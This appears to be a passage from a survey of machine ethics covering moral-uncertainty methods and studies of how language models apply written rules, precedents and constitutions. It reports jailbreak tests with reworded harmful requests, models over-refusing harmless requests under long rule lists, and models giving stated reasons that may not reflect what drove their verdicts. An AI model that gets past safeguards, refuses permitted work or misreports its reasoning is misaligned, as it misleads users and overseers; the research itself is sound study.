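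A third system, HERA, implements several ethical principles and lets its user choose between them. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues find this interesting for comparing the principles' verdicts, but point out in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* that it doesn't show what a robot would do on its own if its principles conflicted.

### One theory, or a list of duties?

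The simplest answer is for the builders to pick a theory. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's current plan for moral machines, which Nallur and colleagues summarise, starts with this step but allows more than one theory. A machine with a single theory is at least predictable. Bench-Capon suggests fitting the theory to the task: fixed rules for small systems whose designers can foresee every situation, calculation of consequences for larger but well-defined problems, and arguments about values where the designers can't foresee enough. This is sensible engineering advice, but a theory that runs well on a task may still give wrong answers.

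Builders who are unsure which ethical theory is right could have the machine follow the one in which they have the highest credence, or degree of belief. Newberry and Ord (2021) raise an objection to this in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose the builders are 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and give egoism the other 10%. If utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible versions, each gets only 9%, so the machine would follow egoism and do things its builders were 90% sure were wrong.

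It could instead choose the action most likely to be permissible, which makes the number of versions irrelevant. But this ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord's example is Kira, who is choosing dinner and would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry:

| Moral view | Credence | Permitted dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts too | 30% | Linguine |
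| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine, lentil curry |

Kira orders the pork pie if she follows her favourite theory. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. But if she is wrong to order the curry, she has probably only missed a slightly nicer meal, whereas if she is wrong to order one of the other dishes, an animal has suffered for it. That difference is a good reason to order the curry, and neither method can take it into account.

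A list of several basic duties, like Ross's or MedEthEx's, is itself an ethical theory, although it seems to avoid the choice between theories. Such a list is attractive because people who will never agree on utilitarianism or Kant can agree that harming, helping and respecting others all matter. But a utilitarian accepts only one of the duties as basic, and a Kantian may deny that other duties can ever outweigh a strict one. Drawing up the list therefore involves an unstated choice between these views.

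### Should the user decide?

Leaving the choice of theory to users respects their values and keeps engineers from imposing their own. But moral decisions usually affect other people too. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects domestic abuse. It may call the police if it acts on behalf of the family, but if it acts on behalf of the abusive husband, it may protect him by not calling.

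Nallur would have the machine consult everyone immediately affected and store their preferences about which principle to use in which kind of situation. His example is a robot with a camera that lets relatives and carers visit an elderly patient remotely. The carer wants to be able to see the patient, but the patient wants privacy in the bedroom. These preferences conflict, so the machine still needs a rule for deciding between them. Changing principles from case to case also risks what Rautenbach and Keet call moral chameleonism, where people adopt whichever theory suits them at the moment.

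Another option is to have stakeholders rank the theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that gives higher-ranked theories priority over lower-ranked ones. In its example, the best plan is to steal insulin under utilitarianism and to wait under an absolute prohibition, so the planner follows whichever ranks higher. This means the planner will accept a disaster by the lower-ranked theory's standards for a trivial gain by the higher-ranked theory's. If stakeholders rank two theories equally because they don't know which is right, the planner needs another method to choose between them.

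### Weighing the theories

The best-known method for that situation is adapted from one for decisions about uncertain facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will mostly relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0, compared with 90 for drug A. Jill should therefore prescribe drug A, even though she knows that either B or C would be better.

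Philosophers who extend this to morality tell the machine to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Let $C_i$ be the credence in theory $i$, and let $W_i(a)$ be how choiceworthy action $a$ is according to that theory. The machine picks the action with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,W_i(a).$$

Suppose Victor has a credence of 0.6 in theory A, under which staying silent about his inexperience is better by 10 units, and a credence of 0.4 in theory B, under which telling his client is better by 30. Silence gets $0.6\times10=6$ and disclosure gets $0.4\times30=12$. He should therefore tell her, even though theory B is less likely, because the difference in value between the two options is three times as large under theory B.

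The 30, however, depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Theory B ranks disclosure above silence, and perhaps determines how large that difference is compared with other differences *within theory B*, but it doesn't determine how B's units compare with A's. If we divide all of B's numbers by three, every comparison inside B stays the same, just as measuring in yards instead of feet changes no distances. Disclosure now gets $0.4\times10=4$, and silence wins by 6 to 4. Silence wins whenever one of B's original units is worth less than half of one of A's, and neither theory settles whether it is.

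*Making decisions under moral uncertainty* gives an example by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which a small disagreement causes this problem. Two utilitarians may agree on everything except whether pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences has value. They still need to know how much pleasure on one theory matches a satisfied preference on the other. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the method only where people can compare differences in choiceworthiness across the theories.

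Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, argues that theories with enough principles in common can often be compared precisely, so the hard cases are not a general argument against hedging. Kira's first three views look like such a group. They give human welfare the same value, so a given gain for Kira can serve as the common unit. Her ban on pork has no such unit in common with them.

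The method can also let a very unlikely theory decide the result if that theory assigns extreme stakes. Suppose Victor gives a credence of 0.001 to a theory on which telling his client would be worse by 10,000 units. That adds 10 to the score for silence, which now wins by about 16 to 12. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected choiceworthiness for this reason and proposes alternatives for machines. Perhaps Victor should have far less than 0.001 credence in such a theory, but then his decision depends on whether his credence is a thousandth or a hundred-thousandth, which hardly anybody can judge.

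### Putting the scales on an equal footing

One fix is to rescale the theories' scores so that each theory has equal influence. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) did this in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* with three small language models, which they trained on examples of utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based judgements. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across the available actions, and weighted the three theories equally because roughly equal shares of philosophers support them.

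The combined system matched everyday moral judgements 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. Three doctoral students in philosophy also compared it with Delphi. It agreed with their judgements on 14 of 16 pairs of actions, while Delphi agreed on 13. None of the students thought either system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. Takeshita and colleagues did not test dilemmas, where the theories would disagree. In their utilitarian examples, only one person's well-being was rated, though utilitarians count everybody's.

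When only two actions are available, rescaling over them also hides how much is at stake, because each theory's scores always end up two standard deviations apart. Victor's silence would win by $0.6\times2=1.2$ to $0.4\times2=0.8$, even if the difference under theory B were 3,000 units. With equal weights and two actions, as in the students' test, the procedure amounts to a majority vote among the three models.

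Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, avoid this by averaging the variance over all the situations a machine encounters, so that a theory has more influence in situations where more is at stake by its own standards. They trained software agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem and compared this method, called variance voting, with Nash voting, in which each theory has its own agent that learns to use a budget of votes strategically.

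Nash voting did badly at compromise. In one test, the options were to push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian theory favoured pushing and the duty-based theory favoured doing nothing. Diverting was a reasonable second choice for both, but the agents normally put all their votes on their first choices, so the theory with the higher credence won. Variance voting chose to divert when the credences were close.

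But variance voting had a stranger fault. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that neither theory would ever choose:

| Theory | Divert, harming one | Do nothing, harming five | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Duty-based | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the credences are 0.7 for the utilitarian theory and 0.3 for the duty-based one, and, as a simplification, that scores are rescaled within this one choice. Without doomsday, diverting wins by 1.4 to 0.6. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviations to about 140 and 4.5. Dividing by these shrinks the utilitarian difference between the first two options from 4 to 0.029, and the duty-based difference from 1 to 0.22. After weighting by credence, doing nothing wins by 0.067 to 0.020. Adding an option that everyone rejects has changed the choice from diverting to doing nothing, which hurts four more people.

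Adjustments probably won't remove every such fault. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without an element of chance can't meet two reasonable demands at once unless it always follows the same voter. The rule should never choose an option when every voter prefers the same alternative, and adding an option nobody picks should not change the result.

A language model could also choose the method. *MET* (2026) prompts a model to select from a list of methods for handling moral uncertainty. With the original numbers, Victor stays silent if the model commits to the most credible theory or chooses the answer most likely to be right. He discloses if it maximises expected value or minimises the worst possible error, which is 10 units if he speaks and 30 if he doesn't. The model's choice of method would therefore decide the case, and it would need a reason for that choice too.

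### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006, a parliament in which every theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before voting. Newberry and Ord's preferred rule then draws the winner by lot, giving each option a chance equal to its share of the votes. A group with 40% of the delegates therefore can't be outvoted every time, so the other delegates have a reason to bargain with it.

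Victor's parliament has 60 delegates for theory A and 40 for theory B. Suppose one of them proposes that he bring in an experienced colleague and tell the client why, without dwelling on his own record. Set each theory's worst option at zero:

| | Silence | Disclosure | Compromise | Expected value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 10 | 0 | 8 | $0.6\times10=6$ |
| Theory B | 0 | 30 | 24 | $0.4\times30=12$ |

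Both groups do better with the compromise than with the lottery, so all 100 delegates can vote for it. If we divide theory B's numbers by three, its delegates compare 8 with 4 instead of 24 with 12 and still prefer the compromise, so nobody has to compare A's units with B's. This is the best argument for the parliament, and expected choiceworthiness lacks this advantage.

It depends on the lottery, though. If the option with the most votes simply won, theory A's 60 delegates could insist on silence and get 10 instead of 8. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model* raises a dilemma about what the delegates should believe. If they believe in a lottery that never takes place, they are bargaining on a false assumption, but if they know that the majority always wins, the majority has no need to bargain. A real lottery solves this, but it sometimes lets a tiny minority win. Where no deal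 is possible, a theory with a single delegate has a 1% chance of getting its way, and about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 such decisions. That risk may be tolerable for Kira's dinner, but not for a hospital robot.

Some decisions don't require a vote between theories. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses splitting charitable donations in proportion to credence in each theory, as some large donors already do. Money is easy to divide this way, but Victor's choice isn't, because he must either tell his client or not.

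In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a parliament of language models. Each delegate has one model that writes answers, one that modifies other delegates' answers and one that scores them. Their example is twenty people on a desert island with little food. The duty-based delegate proposes equal shares, the utilitarian one proposes more for those who contribute most, and the virtue-based one puts the needy first. After two rounds of changes, one answer gives everybody a portion, with priority for those in need, and rewards work with the remainder.

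In the last step, the system picks the answer with the highest total score, weighted by credence. This is expected choiceworthiness again, with each theory's scores placed on a scale from 0 to 1. The bargaining may produce better options, but choosing between them this way assumes that a point from one delegate is worth as much as a point from another.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They gave the 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples of answers that people had scored separately for each of the three theories. The models then scored 20 new answers. Their total squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, or typically 0.22 to 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. When the same models gave a single score for all three theories, without the examples, their total squared errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6.

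That comparison was bound to favour the parliament. One test answer, that lying is wrong even if it hurts nobody, had correct scores of 1 for duty-based ethics, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best single score for all three, 0.63, still has a total squared error of 0.45. The experiment shows that language models can roughly predict how people will score an answer by the standards of three theories. It included no negotiation or voting, so it provides no evidence that a parliament makes better decisions.

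Ouwerx and colleagues also mention Newberry and Ord's finding that a parliament's choices can form a cycle. It can choose silence over disclosure, disclosure over a compromise, and the compromise over silence. Settling many questions in one large bargain makes such cycles less likely, but larger bargains are harder to negotiate.

### Agreement without a theory

Under three of the four theories in Rautenbach and Keet's table, the smart home should call the police, but for different reasons. The utilitarian argument is that reporting all crime keeps the public safe. The Kantian argument is that nobody could want a world in which people report crimes only when it suits them. The religious argument rests on the commandment against lying. Supporters of all three could agree on what the house should do without discussing which theory is right.

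In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that courts often work this way, and called the results incompletely theorised agreements. Judges with different philosophies agree on an outcome, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without resolving their philosophical differences. The idea suits case-based programs because they can store agreed answers without recording anyone's ethical theory. The Andersons' ethicists, for example, were unanimous on most of their test questions.

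Nay (2023) makes a related proposal in *Law Informs Code*, to use democratically endorsed law as the standard for AI. Engineers then don't have to decide whose ethics to use, and courts can settle disputes. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held power. The law also leaves many moral questions open, as the Missouri rule does with Victor's inexperience. And following the law is sometimes a poor excuse, as in Bench-Capon's example of a driver who hits a pedestrian rather than swerve onto the wrong side of the road.

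Such an agreement may not hold in a new case. Suppose the daughter has already given up smoking, and only the family and one police officer would ever hear of the report. Calling the police would now do almost nothing for public safety and would still hurt the family, so the utilitarian argument is now against calling. The Kantian argument is unchanged. The earlier agreement doesn't settle this case because the two arguments reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

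Only the result model of precedent can extend such an agreement to new cases, because the reason model needs a shared reason and the parties have none. Everyone who accepted the first outcome should accept the same outcome in a case where the support for it is at least as strong, provided they agree on which side each factor favours. For instance, if the daughter had been selling marijuana to classmates, all three arguments for calling the police would be at least as strong as before. But when a new consideration favours the losing side, someone has to weigh it, and its weight may differ between theories.

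A machine could run several theories on each new case, act where they agree, and ask a person where they don't. It would not have to commit to one theory, and it would be cautious in the cases that call for caution. But it would need enough time to ask. The smart home can wait until the parents get back, while the control system has only seconds before the train reaches the junction.

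## How well do language models apply written rules and precedents?

Developers can also write rules and past cases in ordinary English and give them to a language model, without first turning them into formulas or factors. The simplest way is to put the text in the prompt along with the user's request. Companies do this with system prompts, standing instructions that come before a conversation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a rule from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 that requires Claude to leave out bullet points and headers whenever a user explicitly asks it to.

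Developers can also train a model to behave as the rules require when it doesn't have them in front of it. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, with techniques that grew out of a method called Constitutional AI. Suppose Victor asks for help with an email that would let his client assume he has handled many such transactions. The training could use his request as follows:

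1. A model writes several possible replies. One drafts the misleading email, and another offers a version that is honest about his record.
2. A model ranks the replies by how well they fit the constitution.
3. Anthropic trains a later model to make replies like the top-ranked one more likely.

Anthropic has used such techniques since 2023, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude also writes other training material, such as conversations where the constitution might be relevant.

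OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, trains a model's reasoning as well as its replies. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe and reproduce it in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules and reasons about the rules before replying. A second model grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones. They then train the model on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to recall them by itself.

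### Why this is neither deduction nor precedent

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text. Rules and cases in the prompt or training data change which text is likely. A model may well write out the four-line argument about Victor correctly, but this process doesn't guarantee that the conclusion follows from the premises.

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a paraphrase of Airbnb's refund policy, which covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. A guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. In six trials, DeepSeek approved the request three times and denied it three times. A theorem prover with fixed premises would have given the same answer every time.

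A past case in a prompt makes some outcomes more likely, by an amount that nobody has chosen, whereas a precedent in Horty's models either forces an outcome or leaves the court free to decide either way.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that models are better compared to judges. Judges extend the pattern of earlier decisions to new cases, much as models extend the patterns in their training data. When past decisions support several answers, judges choose among them using considerations such as justice and policy, and developers try to instil values such as fairness in models for the same purpose. Caputo pairs Constitutional AI with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles, and case-based methods with Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy.

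The comparison with law fits the constitution and the chosen cases better than it fits the training data as a whole. Judges follow a precedent because a court with authority decided it, whereas most of the text a model is trained on has no authority over anyone. Judges also give reasons that later courts can rely on. A model can generate reasons too, but they can be relied on in the same way only if they are related to how it produced its answer.

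### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The leading developers now combine rules with cases. OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its main parts. Hard rules, such as those against helping to make a bomb, apply whatever the user wants. Users can override defaults, such as the tone of a reply. For grey areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to balance and gives short examples of good and bad replies to difficult requests. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply provides the plan, while the bad one first raises ethical questions about the business.

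OpenAI compares the document to a constitution that needs case law because its drafters couldn't foresee everything. It also argues that even a very intelligent model couldn't work out the right behaviour from "be helpful and safe", since intelligence alone doesn't settle which values should take priority. People who understand all the rival ethical theories still disagree, which supports OpenAI's argument.

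Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI does. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the company's January 2026 constitution moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, but kept some absolute limits, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. The philosopher Amanda Askell, its main author, said in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026) that it explains Claude's situation and what matters so that Claude "can use good judgment in difficult cases". The primary audience of *Claude’s Constitution* is Claude itself, while OpenAI's document is mainly for people.

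Neither company claims that its models always do what the documents require. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering every section of the Model Spec that applies to text. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model should write only one. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

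GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies and also got the highest score, so it may have favoured replies like its own. The prompts were simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. OpenAI gives several reasons for the remaining gap. The most relevant is that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then give wrong ones in a new situation. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this but doesn't completely solve it.

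### Long rules, or short rules with cases?

Jin and colleagues tested whether detailed rules are the best guidance for a model. They had in mind harmless requests that a rule would forbid. For example, a rule against helping with cyberattacks would stop a model from helping a teacher who wants students to practise attacking a simple website built for the course. Jin and colleagues expected cases to help a model apply its rules, as precedents help a court.

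The first test compared three prompts. One contained only the request. The second added a long set of safety rules and told the model to cite the relevant ones. The third added a brief rule, such as to respect social norms and the law, along with illustrative cases. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with. "Reworded" requests are ones that an attacker has rephrased to get past the model's safeguards, and their figures are averages over two methods of rephrasing.

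| Model | Harmful requests | Request only | Detailed rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| | Reworded | 31.9 | 70.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | Reworded | 36.4 | 54.8 | 47.0 |
| Deepthought 8B | Plain | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| | Reworded | 66.3 | 41.3 | 34.1 |

Short rules with cases did better than detailed rules in every row. But with reworded requests, both kinds of safety prompt made the two Llama models less safe on average than no safety prompt. Only Deepthought, which was built to reason before answering, became safer.

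The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suspect that a long list of prohibitions makes the models more sensitive to words that can have a violent meaning. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "eliminate" jobs at a company because the word can also mean "kill".

Next they trained the two smaller models on 500 harmful requests, with reasoning based either on detailed rules or on short rules and cases. The version with cases was again safer and more helpful. A cruder method, training the models to refuse all of these requests without giving reasons, made them better at resisting reworded harmful requests in three of four tests, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests.

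Their final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores. The model reasons about a harmful request using short rules and cases. It scores −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with reasoning. A penalty keeps training from changing the model too much. CADA reduced the share of reworded harmful requests that Llama 3 8B complied with from 44% to 20% for one kind of rewording and from 19% to 8% for the other. The share of harmless requests the model answered rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1%. Deepthought improved less on the first kind of rewording, complying with 76% of requests instead of 84%.

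These results favour cases, but the main comparisons added cases and replaced long rules with short ones at the same time, so the improvement may come from dropping the long rules. Testing short rules without cases would help to separate the two effects. CADA's score also gives the model no incentive to reason well, because it rewards the presence of reasoning, whatever its quality. Jin and colleagues chose this because the reasoning was generally sound whenever the model refused correctly.

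The models are also old and small, and GPT-4o mini, another old model, did the grading. A current model might handle a long list of rules without trouble, since OpenAI's models have become better at following very long lists.

### Can models tell which distinctions matter?

CATO's students had to learn when a difference between two cases is important. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a formal version of this skill. Each problem had a new case and a precedent, and each of these had four of CATO's factors. In the first task, a model had to list the distinctions. In the second, it received one distinction and CATO's hierarchy, and had to work out whether a lawyer could emphasise the distinction and whether the other side could downplay it. In the third, it had to find every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer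 could emphasise and the other side could not downplay. A small program applied the definitions to produce the correct answers.

Each task had 253 problems. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, gpt-oss-120b, and two versions of Qwen3, one of which reasons in writing before it answers.

| Task | Five reasoning models | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the distinctions | 100% | 100% |
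| Assess one distinction | 65–92% | 30% |
| List all the significant distinctions | 11–34% | 0% |

The 30% is hardly better than guessing, since two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers.

The collapse on the third task looks worse than it is, because one mistake about one distinction makes the whole answer wrong. Qwen3 with reasoning assessed single distinctions correctly 79% of the time. If a problem has four distinctions and the mistakes are independent, it should get all four right about

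$$0.79^4\approx 0.39$$

of the time, and it actually scored 34%. But this doesn't explain GPT-5's result. It assessed 92% of single distinctions correctly, and two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. Even then it should succeed about half the time, yet no model did better than 34%. Either the problems in the third task were harder, or GPT-5 lost track of the hierarchy when it had to assess several distinctions at once.

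One mistake by gpt-oss-120b shows how this can happen. The plaintiff lost the precedent case. In the new case, unlike in the precedent, the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's, which favours the new plaintiff. The model called this distinction significant because it found nothing in the precedent that also pointed to misappropriation. But the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the secret, which points to misappropriation by another route through the hierarchy. The new defendant can therefore reply that the earlier plaintiff had a comparable argument and still lost.

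Zhang and colleagues also found that models wrote more when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The researchers suggest that the models get stuck in unproductive reasoning. A simpler explanation is that difficult problems take longer and produce more mistakes.

All six models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The scores do show which step was hard. Zhang and Ashley found information about CATO's factors in small models' activations, but a model that recognises a factor still has to use it correctly. The formal part of the work does not need a language model, because the program that produced the correct answers never makes these mistakes. A safer design would have the model identify the factors and leave the comparison to the program.

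### What if the recorded decisions are wrong?

Real case bases contain mistakes, so Yao and colleagues wanted to know how far a wrong decision would spread. They paraphrased nine public policies on refunds, warranties and claims, including those of Airbnb, eBay and Apple. They wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved between 25% and 75% of the time.

Each request had six similar cases written for it, three that clearly deserved approval and three that clearly deserved denial. In the hot-water example, one of the cases deserving approval involved no running water at all. In the cases deserving denial, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests had used up the hot water themselves, or they complained three weeks after leaving and had no evidence. DeepSeek saw three of these cases at a time, recorded as approved, recorded as denied, or without any decision. The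 table shows how often it then approved the original request. Without past cases, it approved 51.5% of requests.

| Past cases shown | Recorded as approved | No decision shown | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the request | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Weaker than the request | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1.

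Under Horty's result model, if the company approved a weaker request, it should approve this one too, and if it denied a stronger request, it should deny this one. DeepSeek's approval rates in these two situations were 76.7% and 6.4%. These rates differ in the direction the model requires, though strict adherence would give 100% and 0%. The comparison is rough because many of the stronger cases depended on a different part of the policy. Precedents in the other two combinations shouldn't constrain the decision, since a refund to someone who had no water doesn't settle the hot water request. But approvals fell to 40.0% when stronger requests had been approved and to 32.1% when weaker ones had been denied.

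Following past decisions is sometimes reasonable. Three people who judged 40 of the requests found that the policy didn't directly settle 35 of them. In such cases, earlier decisions can show how the company understands a phrase like "minor inconvenience", much as McLaren's program used past cases to interpret the engineering code. However, the models were told to apply the written criteria, and many of the recorded decisions were deliberately wrong. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced their effect only from 39 points to 29, while warning it that some might be wrong reduced the effect to 22.

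Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small, a medium and a large model from each of Anthropic and OpenAI. They also used a second set of past cases, which differed from the request only on the criterion that made the request a close call. The table shows the change in approvals with this second set, in percentage points. The last column compares stronger with weaker cases when neither had a recorded decision.

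| Model | "Approve" instead of "deny" | Stronger instead of weaker cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +31.3 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +23.1 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −3.6 (could be chance) | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +36.4 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +2.3 (could be chance) | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −7.9 | −41.0 |

On average, the largest models, Opus and Sol, did not follow the recorded decisions, and Sol moved slightly against them. Opus's near-zero average includes changes in both directions, with "approve" labels raising approvals for 11 requests and lowering them for 20.

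Wrong decisions in the stored cases also affected one model's answers when a search engine chose the cases. Yao and colleagues put 780 cases in a database and used a keyword search to retrieve the three closest to each request. When they reversed every stored decision, DeepSeek's answers moved 25 points towards the reversed decisions. The researchers detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

But correct past cases made Opus and Sol less accurate, lowering their agreement with the three human judges by 20 and 15 points, respectively, compared with using no cases. Precedents did help in Chen and Zhang's experiment, but those precedents came from the same communities as the correct answers, so they contained information about local standards that the written guidelines lacked. Yao and colleagues' human judges, by contrast, worked from the written policy alone.

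### Is the shift a bias or a fair comparison?

All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when they saw stronger cases, even when those cases came without recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models may use the other cases to notice what a request lacks (discriminative inference), or that strong cases may raise the models' standard for approval (contrast bias). DeepSeek's shift was about the same whether the human judges would have approved or denied the request, which doesn't favour either explanation.

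The first one has some merit. "Minor" is a relative term, and someone who has seen a guest lose all running water has a better idea of what a serious problem looks like. People improve their judgement by comparing cases, and casuists recommend doing so.

For this task, though, the shift looks like a bias. A case without a decision doesn't show where the company draws the line, and other guests' complaints don't change whether this guest's hot water worked. DeepSeek approved the refund six times out of six beside the weaker cases and never beside the stronger ones. Two guests with the same complaint could therefore get different answers, which precedent should prevent. Sol also agreed with the human judges on 94.9% of requests when it saw no past cases, and less often whenever it saw cases without decisions, whether stronger or weaker. If comparison were improving its judgement, agreement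 should have gone up.

Showing both stronger and weaker cases for each request might cancel some of the shift, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this. Their results also depend on the requests they chose, which were close calls for DeepSeek but may not have been for the other models. Judgments of clear requests would probably shift less.

### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

Moor wanted justifications that people can examine, and language models seem to offer them because they readily explain their decisions. But a justification is much less useful if something else produced the verdict. In the hot-water case, changing the decisions on the weaker cases from "deny" to "approve" took DeepSeek from no approvals to six out of six. One reason it gave for approving was that the hot water was an advertised amenity that didn't work. Yao and colleagues print only a shortened version of this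 reason, which cites the policy but not the past decisions that had changed the answer.

Most tests of models' moral judgement would miss this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations published between 2020 and 2025. All but one scored the model's verdicts, but only 33 required reasons. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, which anyone advising Victor would need.

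When researchers do collect reasons, they find that models can agree with people for different ones. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority's verdict about 88% of the time. For scenarios about everyday wrongs, everyone also chose from ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. If $A$ and $B$ are the principles that two judges chose for a scenario, their overlap is

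$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 1 if they chose the same principles and 0 if they had none in common. Between a person and a model, the average overlap was 0.35.

Two people's reasons overlapped by only 0.42, so the models' reasons differed from people's only a little more than people's differed from one another's. The three leading models' reasons overlapped with each other by 0.69, which may matter more than the gap with people. Someone who hears the same reason from several models could mistake it for a consensus, when a group of people would have raised a wider range of considerations. Machidon and colleagues add that stated reasons are not evidence of what caused an answer.

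Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, checked whether models' choices fit their reasons. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Another model then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The models gave reasons from the top two stages 86% of the time, whereas about half of human adults reason at the fourth stage, appealing to law and social order. Reasons and actions were fairly closely associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, often combined high-stage reasons with what Kasat and colleagues classed as lower-stage actions.

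Kohlberg's stages probably don't apply to actions. In his theory, Heinz could steal the drug or leave it at any stage, and his reasons determine which stage he is at. The mismatch between models' reasons and actions may therefore come partly from assigning stages to the actions. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the reasons came first, since a model could pick an action and then write a reason to suit it.

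Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, defend the models on a different issue. For an earlier benchmark, philosophers listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should consider, and models' essays covered only some of them. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists instead of essays. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the models' essays. In a larger comparison, the philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the philosophers'.

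This is good evidence that models know which considerations are relevant, though the measure is generous. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a long list of fairly general points may be enough to do well. It also doesn't show whether models use what they know, since a model could list every relevant consideration and still base its judgement on an irrelevant one. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details changed models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

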